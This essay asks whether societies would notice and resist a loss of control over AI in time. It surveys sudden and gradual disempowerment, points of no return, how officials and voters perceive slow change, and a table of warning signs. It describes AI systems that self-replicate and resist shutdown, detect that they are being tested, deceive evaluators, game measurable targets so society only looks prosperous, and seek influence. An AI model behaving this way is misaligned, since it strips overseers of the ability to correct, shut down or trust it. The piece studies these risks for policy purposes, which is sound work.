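# Would people recognise and resist a loss of control over AI before it is too late?

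## What it means to lose control of AI, and when it is too late

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that shape their lives. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this worry early in the history of computing. It now appears in law, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues recount in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the safety incidents that developers of the most advanced systems must report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess and reduce that risk.

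There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research compared published definitions and found that they differ on how capable an AI system would have to be and on whether people could ever regain control. The EU code, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not say whether the loss is permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The choice of definition matters to anyone watching for loss of control. A loose definition would count any chatbot that disobeys an instruction, and Stix and colleagues worry that repeated false alarms will lead people to dismiss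 the whole danger as speculation. But if the definition is too strict, the term applies only once it is too late to help. It is simpler to treat loss of control as a state that may or may not last, and to call the moment it becomes permanent the point of no return.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or constrain what follows while that can still change the outcome. An off switch alone doesn't provide this control, because it protects very little if nobody has the information, authority, independence and time to use it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might still be able to shut AI down but find it very hard to do, because infrastructure and institutions depend on it and would need substitutes. For example, a grid operator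 might be able to shut off the AI only by cutting off the electricity.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Control also always belongs to a particular person or group, so a company may be firmly in charge of a system while the people who live with its effects can no longer influence them.

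### Sudden and gradual loss

In a sudden loss of control, AI systems seize power or escape. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a model that obtains computing power on its own, copies itself to new servers and adapts when people try to shut it down. If such a model were also dangerous and escaped, governments could still try disrupting electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, according to a RAND report Barnett cites. Even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against pulses.

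A sudden loss of control over AI may come with little warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares it to the Chilean coup of September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 percent. The analogy is loose, because human soldiers carried out the coup, but it illustrates that official measures of public support can rise shortly before a government loses power.

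*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of control, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any coordinated seizure of power. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. In a hypothetical example, that share falls toward zero while the economy booms, and households live comfortably on dividends or a basic income. AI systems choose the investments and suppliers, and a growing share of output goes into computing infrastructure for purposes that no person chose. Companies and governments no longer need people's work, so they have less reason to heed what people want.

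Most research on "loss of control" leaves out this second, gradual picture. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on the subject to AI systems that actively undermine control, and Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also excludes it. The paper reviews 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, all in systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and rates loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The available research therefore offers a cautious, somewhat dated assessment of sudden loss of control and very little on the gradual form.

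The two forms can also combine. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in market value vanished in the process. The crash took minutes, as Chin observes, but a years-long shift to automated trading had made it possible.

### The point of no return

If people want to know how long they have, the date on which AI visibly takes over is the wrong one to look for. The forecaster Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that what counts is the day on which those trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it, and that this could come years earlier. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

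- A superhuman system is still sealed inside its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals people intend, rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time left to convince them.
- Fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- Persuasion tools have wrecked public debate so thoroughly that no government will take the danger seriously.

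In two of these cases, the obstacle is that other people have to be convinced. This makes the deadline hard to define, because the time it takes to convince them is already part of the response, and including it in the deadline would count the same delay twice. A stricter definition avoids this by setting the point of no return at the moment after which people could no longer regain control even if they all wanted to. Political deadlock then counts as a slow response, which may or may not end in time.

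Even on the strict definition, it can become too late before anyone feels harm, as Barnett explains. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, an operation large enough for governments to find and monitor, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come to about one terabyte for the largest open models, and nobody can prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. If the model is dangerous enough, it may be too late on the day its training ends, when there are no victims and quite possibly no news coverage. Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the training of such a model and continued progress in training methods.

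The point of no return is less absolute when people lose control gradually. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise by normal means because doing so would cost too much compared with using the AI. A society in which everyone wanted to rebuild it despite the cost might still manage to. The strict point of no return would then come somewhat later, when people no longer control the resources needed to rebuild.

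Nobody knows where either limit lies. Barnett concludes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, and that governments may learn of a threshold only after crossing it. Economic statistics are unlikely to help much. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world economic growth visibly speeds up, but acknowledges that the arguments are inconclusive.

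Some experts are less worried because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, or AI never to become capable enough to escape human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines a related argument, that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can step in. Few people deny that such checkpoints exist, but they disagree about which ones count. A checkpoint after the arrival of a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability) may be of little use, since such a system would expect a shutdown and prepare for it. If control is lost gradually, every election and every budget is a checkpoint, and none looks like the last chance to step in.

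### A test of time

Whether a society would catch the danger comes down to comparing two lengths of time. One is its response time, the total time it needs to see a danger, believe it, agree on a measure and put the measure into effect. The other is the time left before the point of no return. Start both clocks when the danger first gives a sign that somebody could notice. The society keeps control only if

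*time to see + time to believe + time to agree + time to act < time left before the point of no return.*

The deadline can fall during any of the four stages, which gives four ways to fail:

1. Not seen. A company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model, and no official ever knew that it existed.
2. Seen but not believed. Evaluators report that a model deceives its testers, and ministers put the result down to an artificial experiment.
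3. Believed but not acted on. Two rival governments both accept that AI development has become too dangerous, and neither slows down because neither can check on the other.
4. Acted on too late. A court orders a developer to delete a model after copies have already left the building.

A society can run out of time at a late stage of its response because earlier stages took too long. In a hypothetical case, a society has ten years to respond but needs four to see the danger, three to believe it, two to agree on a measure and two to carry it out, so it finishes a year too late. People looking back might blame the officials who carried out the measure, although seeing and believing the danger took seven of the ten years.

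Safety engineers work with a similar list. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes four ways a controller (whoever or whatever steers a process) can fail: it gets wrong or late feedback, it takes an unsafe action despite correct feedback, something blocks the right action before it reaches the process, or the process no longer responds. Believing and agreeing need separate entries in our list because, while a few people in a control room can decide what to do about a reactor, people across a society have to be convinced there is a problem and then bargain over the response.

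As people come to depend on AI, they have more to lose by restraining it, and agreeing on restraints takes longer. Meanwhile, the time left to act may shrink. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A rule that governs only large data centres could therefore become useless while legislators are still debating it.

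### The Collingridge dilemma

Technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the trade-off between knowing enough and acting soon enough in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), well before modern AI. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In terms of the time test, a society that moves early struggles to see and believe, while one that waits struggles to agree and act. Bengio and colleagues call much the same problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". Early action can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

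*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, checks the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but often manageable. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. That worked because engineers understood exhaust fumes and the damage was mostly reversible. With nuclear power, nobody could reliably calculate the risk of a rare disaster, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and designers could add many layers of protection.

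The article groups AI with technologies so diffuse and poorly defined that knowledge and control are both weak. That seems right for the gradual form, where the harm depends on how millions of people and firms use AI, but it is too pessimistic for the sudden form, at least for now. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of those chips are in relatively few large data centres, so the start of the process is concentrated, more like nuclear power than exhaust pipes. Collingridge also offered remedies, which Genus and Stirling think his readers neglect. They include keeping options open, choosing technologies that people can correct, and managing entrenchment. Barnett's advice to track chips and keep their production concentrated is an attempt to keep an option open.

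### Who has to see it

"Society" does not see anything. Particular people do, and those with the best view are rarely those with the power to act.

Staff at AI companies would probably be the first to notice a system getting out of control, since they work with models before release. But they depend on the company for their living, and Barnett argues that the leaders of these companies tend to believe in the benefits of building advanced AI. Outside evaluators are more independent but have less access. Their test results are also becoming less trustworthy because models can now often detect when someone is testing them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Uuk and colleagues add that published assessments tend to lag behind the newest systems, and that after release the worst incidents might go undetected.

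Officials have legal authority, but most of what they know comes from companies and evaluators, and they must weigh a warning against the fear of falling behind another country. Voters can remove officials, but they mostly encounter AI as a useful product or a companion, and people who enjoy its benefits every day have some reason to doubt a stranger's warning. The response takes longer each time a warning passes from one group to the next, from engineers to evaluators to ministers to voters.

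People would probably notice in that order if the loss were sudden. Engineers are no better placed than anyone else to notice a gradual loss, because it can happen without anything going wrong in the model. A bookkeeper whose firm has stopped hiring and a tax official would each see a different part of it, and neither would have much reason to call it a loss of control over AI.

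## What signs a gradual loss of control would give

A gradual loss of control would give plenty of signs, but most of them would look like good news or ordinary change. The economy would grow, public services would get faster, and people would enjoy what they read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case that people could lose their influence while all this went on. Their argument, which is about incentives, suggests where to look for signs and why an observer might still see nothing wrong.

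### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose between products. They also steer them without trying, because very little gets done without human work and thought. The farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee have never given the customer a thought. They supply it because the customer can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work.

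People have influence simply because they are needed, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it, and AI could take that influence away. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the judgement to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate and why. AI systems may handle both the tasks and the judgement. Institutions would then need people less, and deliberate efforts to influence them would also lose force, since a strike puts little pressure on a company that can operate without the strikers. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI systems might pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.

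Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning rather than measurements, and their starting point is open to doubt. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with their conclusion but objects, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that existing institutions often serve people terribly and get by only because modern societies have so much to spare. If he is right, the signs are harder to read, because an observer would have to distinguish a new kind of decline from ordinary bad government.

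### The economy

The share of national income that goes to workers is the obvious measure to watch, but wages could be falsely reassuring for years. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. A finance minister looking at wages in the early years would correctly conclude that AI was good for workers at that point.

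Spending on skills might fall before AI can do the work, because firms and students have less reason to invest in an ability that they expect AI to take over. The cut leaves fewer skilled people, which gives firms another reason to automate. But to a single college or personnel department, closing a training course looks like sensible planning.

Employment figures may not help much either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the values of their human members less and less, human influence will fall even though the same number of people are employed. For example, an accountant who used to decide how to treat difficult cases might now approve what the software proposes, and would still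 be counted as employed.

Household spending makes up around 70 percent of the US economy. If that share fell while the economy grew, more of the country's output would be going to something other than what households buy. But a boom in data centre construction would count as investment, which economists usually welcome.

The late signs would include material hardship. AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and goods that need a lot of these would become expensive or disappear from shops. Entertainment and advice might be nearly free at the same time, so average prices could look tolerable even if rent and heating were too expensive. Governments would presumably respond, but perhaps to the wrong problem. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, they would keep rushing emergency relief to visibly collapsing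 industries and neglect the slow loss of people's economic role.

### Culture

Ideas, habits and stories have always needed people to spread them, which has roughly limited the damage they can do. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural material, so an idea, habit or story can spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

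Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example of an AI persona spreading without anyone deciding that it should. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a volatile and manipulative persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves in much the same way after a few lines of prompting.

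An observer could look for a rising share of popular content made by AI systems, more people getting their news and advice mainly through AI, and more human artists shaping their work to suit the software that recommends it. But people may like the results, and human culture might even flourish, so counting songs and exhibitions would not reveal a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the countries around them.

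Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this, because culture also forms the preferences they would judge by. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole process begins in culture, because people take from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If so, the earliest signs would also be the least trustworthy. The evidence is thin, however. The paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but it cites only one work, from 2014, in support. The process could just as well begin in the economy, since a firm can automate to cut costs without any change in its values.

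### The state

The improvement might be most convincing in government. Kulveit and colleagues imagine less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services. Elections take place on schedule, and the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. *Policy myopia* predicts that democracy will survive in form for decades while its decisions become impossible for anyone to understand. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within "five or 10 or 20 years" people will no longer understand finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

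Some signs would be visible inside institutions, such as officials who can no longer explain a decision without asking the system that made it, or an oversight board that needs a second AI to check the first. A lack of protest would be harder to interpret, because both a popular government and one that could predict and prevent unrest would face very few protests.

Much of this is also true of any complicated modern state. Legislators already rely on staff and lobbyists to draft bills they have not read closely. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. The amount of delegation is therefore fairly weak evidence of a loss of control. It would be more useful to know when a minister last rejected the system's advice, and whether the department could have carried on without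 it.

### How one loss hides another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between the economy, culture and the state through the same connections that people usually expect to keep them in check, such as government regulation of markets and the influence of public opinion on governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers has a similar motive, and each round of replacement gives it more money to spend on that influence.

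A fix in one area can also move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every household an income. Poverty and public alarm both fall, but households now depend for income on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. Or suppose regulators protect citizens from manipulative AI content, and in doing so gain power over what citizens may see and say. An economist would count the first case as a success and a media scholar might count the second as one, but a constitutional lawyer should worry about both.

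A modest decline in several areas at once is more alarming than a large change in one, because one area could no longer easily make up for another. It is also much harder to notice, since few people have the job of watching all three areas.

### How long is gradual?

"Gradual" suggests generations, but the process could be much faster. Mowshowitz stresses that it is gradual only by comparison with an overnight takeover. Benjamin Todd, summarising the argument, suggested that it might take five to ten years. The researcher known as Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away, and human extinction ten to twenty. These are personal estimates, without a model that readers could check. If they are roughly right, people would have little time to notice anything, because five years covers only one or two elections in most democracies and five editions of an annual labour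 survey.

Paul Christiano set out an earlier version in *What failure looks like* (2019), which is more pessimistic on one point. AI systems that learn by trial and error are good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their control over resources. At first, people notice when a measure misleads them and fix it. Eventually, fixing the measures becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people give that job to AI systems too and judge the result by another measure.

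In Kulveit and colleagues' comfortable scenario, real prosperity distracts people from what they are losing, whereas in Christiano's, the AI systems have learned to make society look prosperous. For example, complaints about the police fall because the system suppresses them. An official who relies on the figures therefore knows less about policing than a citizen who has tried to report a burglary.

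Christiano expects people to sense that something is wrong. There may be populist campaigns for reform, mostly misdirected, while educated opinion stays divided because people are getting richer and the problems resemble familiar ones such as corporate lobbying. Even after years of warning signs, most people may never agree that things have gone badly wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a loss of control that ends abruptly. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and would make themselves useful until nobody could remove them. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money. But if engineers handled the small failures well, there might never be a medium-sized one to alarm the public. The first large failure could then come during a war or a natural disaster, with many systems failing together.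 Christiano also describes a quiet ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. That would be about as clear a sign as possible, but any forceful response would depend on the same systems that had failed to carry out the order. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that after people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world will not want them to.

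### Harms that add up

A slow loss of control could also be very visible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that many smaller disruptions from AI could wear down a society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through their connected appliances, and surveillance is almost everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent hold over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response before regional conflicts grow into wars.

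People would easily notice 40 percent of jobs disappearing. This version allows the most warning of the three, with more than a decade of visible harm before the blackout. But people would struggle to believe that the harms were connected. Privacy regulators would handle the surveillance, labour ministries the unemployment and security agencies the break-ins. Each might do a decent job, but nobody would be responsible for society's shrinking capacity to absorb the next shock. Kasirzadeh also expects partial recoveries, and after each one it would be natural to think that the worst was over.

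One objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with bodies in each sector sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. That would help but wouldn't fully answer the objection, because regulators could have excellent data on each harm and still not know how much more their society could withstand. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that it is still an open question which signals would show that a society was near a critical threshold, and leaves the value of any such threshold to other work.

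### Would votes, property and peace be enough?

A good objection to all of these accounts is that it is hard to see who would let things get very bad if AI systems reported more or less honestly on what they do, people still owned them and kept the profits, elections were free, and no major war limited people's choices. Shareholders who disliked what their companies were doing could change it. Voters would readily support a politician who asked why the country was building computing centres when families could not find homes. On this view, the more realistic danger is that a few owners or rulers gain too much power, which people have centuries of practice in recognising.

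Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper makes a similar assumption, that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects owners to give up control of their systems, because those who let their systems act alone will outcompete those who insist on approving every step.

Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer similarly. On property, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. On voting, they would say that people can vote freely while the important decisions happen elsewhere. Countries still face pressure to compete in peacetime, since one that holds back to preserve its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies also gain more from getting around restrictions that cost more.

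This reply shows that rights can lose their force, but not that people would fail to use them while they still worked. It also assumes that AI keeps advancing. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička finds this assumption throughout the gradual accounts. The aristocrats are an imperfect comparison too, because they lost out to other people. The objection is strongest against the miserable endings, where families go without homes and voters have something definite to be angry about. It is much weaker against the comfortable ones, where people are well fed and entertained but no longer decide anything important. A few owners might stay in charge, but everyone else would still have lost control.

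### If people agree to hand over control

People might also give up control knowingly, because they thought AI would use it better. The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Unnamed sources quoted in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, said some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. If statistics show that a machine drives more safely, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. The same might be true of insisting on human officials if a machine prevents disasters better than they can.

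Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke out against a handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. After the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that Axios stood by its story.

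Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug or writing software, which he often favours. He would still slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives little protection against a gradual loss of control, which happens almost entirely through tasks. Drafting a bill, assessing a benefit claim and choosing a supplier are all tasks. A country could automate each of them for good reasons and end up governed by AI without any parliament having voted for it, so people watching for a formal handover might never see one.

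Amodei's rivals have the same problem. He accused them of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Amodei competes with them, and his company had gone public the week before. But whatever they say in favour of human agency, all of these companies do sell products that take over more and more work.

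Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that much of the industry already expects AI to take over the running of companies and governments. He argues against this expectation in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He told a Harvard audience that people share the expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone who builds AI at a large company similarly describes rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as the only option he can see, though not the one he would prefer.

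Nobody really knows how common this view is. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but one writer's informal estimate is weak evidence. Williams (2026) repeats the figure in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* and also says that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, offers a less sinister reading, in which most AI companies know that a handover is a bad solution but have no better plan.

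An open handover would be the easiest form of loss to see, because people would be debating it in the news, but it might also be the hardest to treat as a danger. Engineers who think the outcome inevitable have little reason to raise an alarm, and supporters would count each step as progress. Whether an approved handover is a loss of control depends on whether people could take the authority back. Voters can give an AI system power for a few years, as they do with a government, but they cannot consent on behalf of people who want it back twenty years later and find that nobody remembers how to do the work. Anyone judging such a proposal should ask who could revoke it and whether they could do so without the system's help.

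Each sign of a gradual loss has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What masks it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers receive a shrinking share of national income | Rising output, early wage growth, dividends or a basic income | National statisticians, tax officials |
| Firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over | It looks like sensible planning | Colleges, apprenticeship schemes, recruiters |
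| Staff approve what AI proposes instead of deciding | Job numbers stay the same | The staff themselves, auditors |
| Housing, energy and other necessities cost more as AI companies outbid people | Cheap entertainment and services hold average prices down | Poorer households, energy regulators |
| AI systems make or select most of what people read and watch | People like it, and human artists are busier than ever | Platform employees, publishers, teachers |
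| Officials cannot explain or reverse a decision without AI | Services are faster and corruption is lower | Case workers, judges, ombudsmen |
| Elections change the government but not what it does | They are free and take place on time | Legislative staff, former ministers |
| Protest dies away | It looks like contentment | Organisers, civil liberties lawyers |
| Official figures improve while people's own experience does not | The figures | Front-line workers, independent pollsters |
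| Different harms pile up, and recovery from each takes longer | Separate agencies handle them, and partial recoveries bring relief | Insurers, emergency planners |
| Leaders give orders that have no effect | Until then, the systems have obeyed | Military officers and ministers, probably too late |
| People approve a transfer of authority that they cannot revoke | It is popular, lawful and brings real benefits | Constitutional lawyers, opposition parties, any attentive voter |

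## Whether people notice slow change

Whether anyone picks up these signs depends on how well people notice slow change. The popular story of the boiling frog, which leaps out of hot water but stays and dies in water that is heated slowly, is wrong about frogs but partly right about people, though for a different reason.

### The boiling frog

The story of the boiling frog has some basis in nineteenth-century physiology. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz found that a frog without a brain stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. But Goltz heated the water quite fast, by almost 4 °C a minute. Heinzmann reported in 1872 that even a normal frog would stay put if the water warmed by less than 0.2 °C a minute, and Carl Fratscher reported the same in 1875. One of Fratscher's frogs stayed in water that warmed from 20 °C to 38 °C over 2 hours and 16 minutes, and eventually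 stopped breathing. Another frog became agitated and tried to get out when Fratscher turned up the flame.

Modern biologists reject the story. According to Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians cope with heat, a frog in water that warms by about 1 °C a minute becomes more and more active and jumps out if it can. In 2018 Agustín Camacho and colleagues at the University of São Paulo gradually heated bullfrogs in a dry container. All 15 healthy frogs left, at about the same body temperature however fast the container warmed. Eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. The heating was never quite as slow as Fratscher's, but healthy frogs do leave when their surroundings gradually get too hot.

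A frog can notice slow warming because its body responds to the temperature itself. People have no such sense for most of what matters in a society. To judge whether wages, public debate or their own influence are normal, they have to compare them with something, usually what they remember.

### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how slow decline can go unnoticed in a short 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured any decline from there. The next generation started work when there were fewer fish, and took that smaller number as normal. The profession could therefore lose track of how many fish the sea once held, even if every scientist counted accurately. One of Pauly's examples is a colleague's grandfather,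 who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting caught in his nets.

Pauly was writing about generations, but people's sense of what is normal can shift within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied all 2.18 billion tweets with a known location in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how many tweets mentioned the weather when the temperature differed from the 1981–1990 average for that county and week of the year. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, the researchers could compare people for whom a certain temperature was new with people who had lived with it for years.

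People talked about unusual weather, but they got used to it quickly. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold no longer drew extra comment once it had recurred for more than five years in a row. Comments on humid heat faded even faster, although that sample was smaller and the estimate less precise. From the cold-weather data, Moore and colleagues concluded that people compare today's weather with that of roughly two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to two to four years ago.

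To check whether people commented less because they had adapted and no longer minded, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after they had stopped remarking on them. In a gradual loss of control over AI, a lack of complaints would likewise be poor evidence that people were content.

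A little arithmetic shows why steady change is so easy to miss. If something changes by the same amount each year, and people compare the present with a time a fixed number of years ago, then

*change people notice = yearly change × number of years they look back.*

Suppose AI makes a growing share of a ministry's decisions, rising by 5 percentage points a year, and staff compare the present with four years ago. From year four on, they will see a rise of 20 points, even after 12 years, when the true rise is 60. They would see a bigger change only if the rise sped up. Moore and colleagues find a similar pattern when they apply their estimate to high-emissions climate projections. The United States gets far hotter over the century, but compared with what people have come to expect, the average year is only slightly warm, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than normal.

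This might not apply so well to AI. Weather varies a lot from week to week, which helps to hide a small trend, whereas anyone who compares AI in 2026 with AI in 2020 can see the difference. Fast change is also easier to notice. If a loss of control took only five years, people who looked back two to eight years would mostly be comparing the present with a time near or before the start. They would easily see that the technology had improved, but their own influence over a company or a government is much harder to observe and may change at a different pace.

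Tweets are also an imperfect measure of what people notice. Someone can stop tweeting about the heat and still know from the news that the climate is warming.

### Trends and events

How people learn about a slow change affects how serious they think it is. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), 799 people read about a fictional town with a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

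On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The difference is modest, at about 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but it appeared again in repeat experiments, including one with data from five real lakes. People who saw only the lake record also thought the temperature had risen more than people who saw the temperatures did.

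To find out why, Liu and colleagues asked another 398 people whether the graphs contained a sudden change. None of them did, because the researchers had generated both types with a constant rate of change. Yet 73 percent of those who saw a lake graph reported one, compared with 56 percent of those who saw a temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more on when the change supposedly happened. In both groups, people who reported a sudden change rated the impact of climate change higher.

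Even an ideal statistician could make this mistake. Liu and colleagues built a model that uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, to work out how likely it is that a series changed abruptly in any given year:

*P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i).*

In the simplest version of the model, every year starts out equally likely to be the break, so the result depends on how well the data fit two separate periods divided at year *i*. For the lake, the periods can differ only in how often it froze. If it froze in most early winters and few late ones, two different rates fit well, and the model infers a jump. Temperatures have both an average and a spread around it, so the model can treat a run of mild winters as ordinary variation.

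The experiments do not show that people cannot see trends. A rating of 6.6 out of 10 is fairly high, and in a follow-up experiment the temperature graph raised people's ratings compared with seeing no climate data. But the participants had a great advantage over real residents, because they saw eighty years of data on one page. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of Florida residents who had only their own experience to go on. Many could not detect a five-year rise in temperature, and residents' beliefs and party affiliation influenced their sense of risk more than the actual change did.

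People may not notice a danger that shows only as a trend, and those who do may interpret it according to their politics. A gradual loss of control would produce few events as clear as a lake that fails to freeze. The share of income going to workers might fall by half a percentage point in a year. Elections would still take place, so people would still be reassured by the best-known yes-or-no test of democracy. Some events would be clear, such as the closure of the last training course for a profession, which is a reason to build alarms around yes-or-no questions.

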